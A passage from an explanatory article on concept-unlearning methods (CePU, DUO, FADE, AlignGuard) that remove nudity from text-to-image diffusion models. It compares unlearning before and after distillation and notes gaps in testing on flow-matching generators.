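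A smaller test used objects that look alike. After CePU removed German shepherds, the classifier recognized none of them, down from 98%, while its average accuracy on five similar breeds fell only from 79.0% to 77.8%. FADE left 2% recognizable and lowered the average for the other breeds to 75.3%. This is encouraging, though dog breeds have established names and a classifier that can tell them apart. Nobody has run a comparable test of CePU on harmless pictures that resemble nudity.

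### Should unlearning come before or after distillation?

A developer could instead unlearn nudity from the original generator and then distill it. Patel and colleagues compared unlearning before distillation, using DUO, with unlearning after it, using CePU, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The counts are NudeNet detections on I2P prompts.

| Model | Detections | CLIPScore (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 291 | 0.317 |
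| Original, then DUO | 21 | 0.313 |
| Original, then DUO, then distillation | 20 | 0.303 |
| Distilled | 290 | 0.302 |
| Distilled, then CePU | 19 | 0.302 |

The two routes give practically the same results. Unlearning the distilled model took about 15 minutes on one A5000, a workstation GPU, while distillation took about 24 hours on four. Another published distillation run, cited by Patel and colleagues, used 72 larger GPUs for 36 hours.

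The saving matters to anyone who has only the distilled model, or who discovers a problem after distilling. It doesn't apply to a developer who is about to distill a generator anyway, because that developer has to run the distillation in both cases, and DUO took only about 15 minutes. The unlearning survived distillation in this experiment, though Patel and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees it will. The experiment tested only one generator and one set of prompts, and those prompts weren't attacks.

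### Are any released generators trained this way?

No developer's model card from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe training a commercial or flagship open generator with DUO, AlignGuard, CePU or another safety preference objective. Developers may still use such training, since their safety documentation often doesn't name the loss function. The clearest public examples are still the research versions of Stable Diffusion that AlignGuard's developers put online.

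There also seem to be no published tests of these three methods on current flow-matching generators. Stable Diffusion 3 dates from 2024, and CePU's test models all descend from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. The conversion between noise and velocity suggests that a preference loss should work on a newer flow-matching model, but a developer would have to choose the layers to train, find a new $\beta$ and run attacks designed for that model. For a distilled flow-matching generator, the developer would also have to test whether CePU keeps its advantage over DUO. Patel and colleagues leave violence, hate, self-harm and the removal of several concepts at once to future work, so even the range of harms that AlignGuard covers is untested on few-step models.
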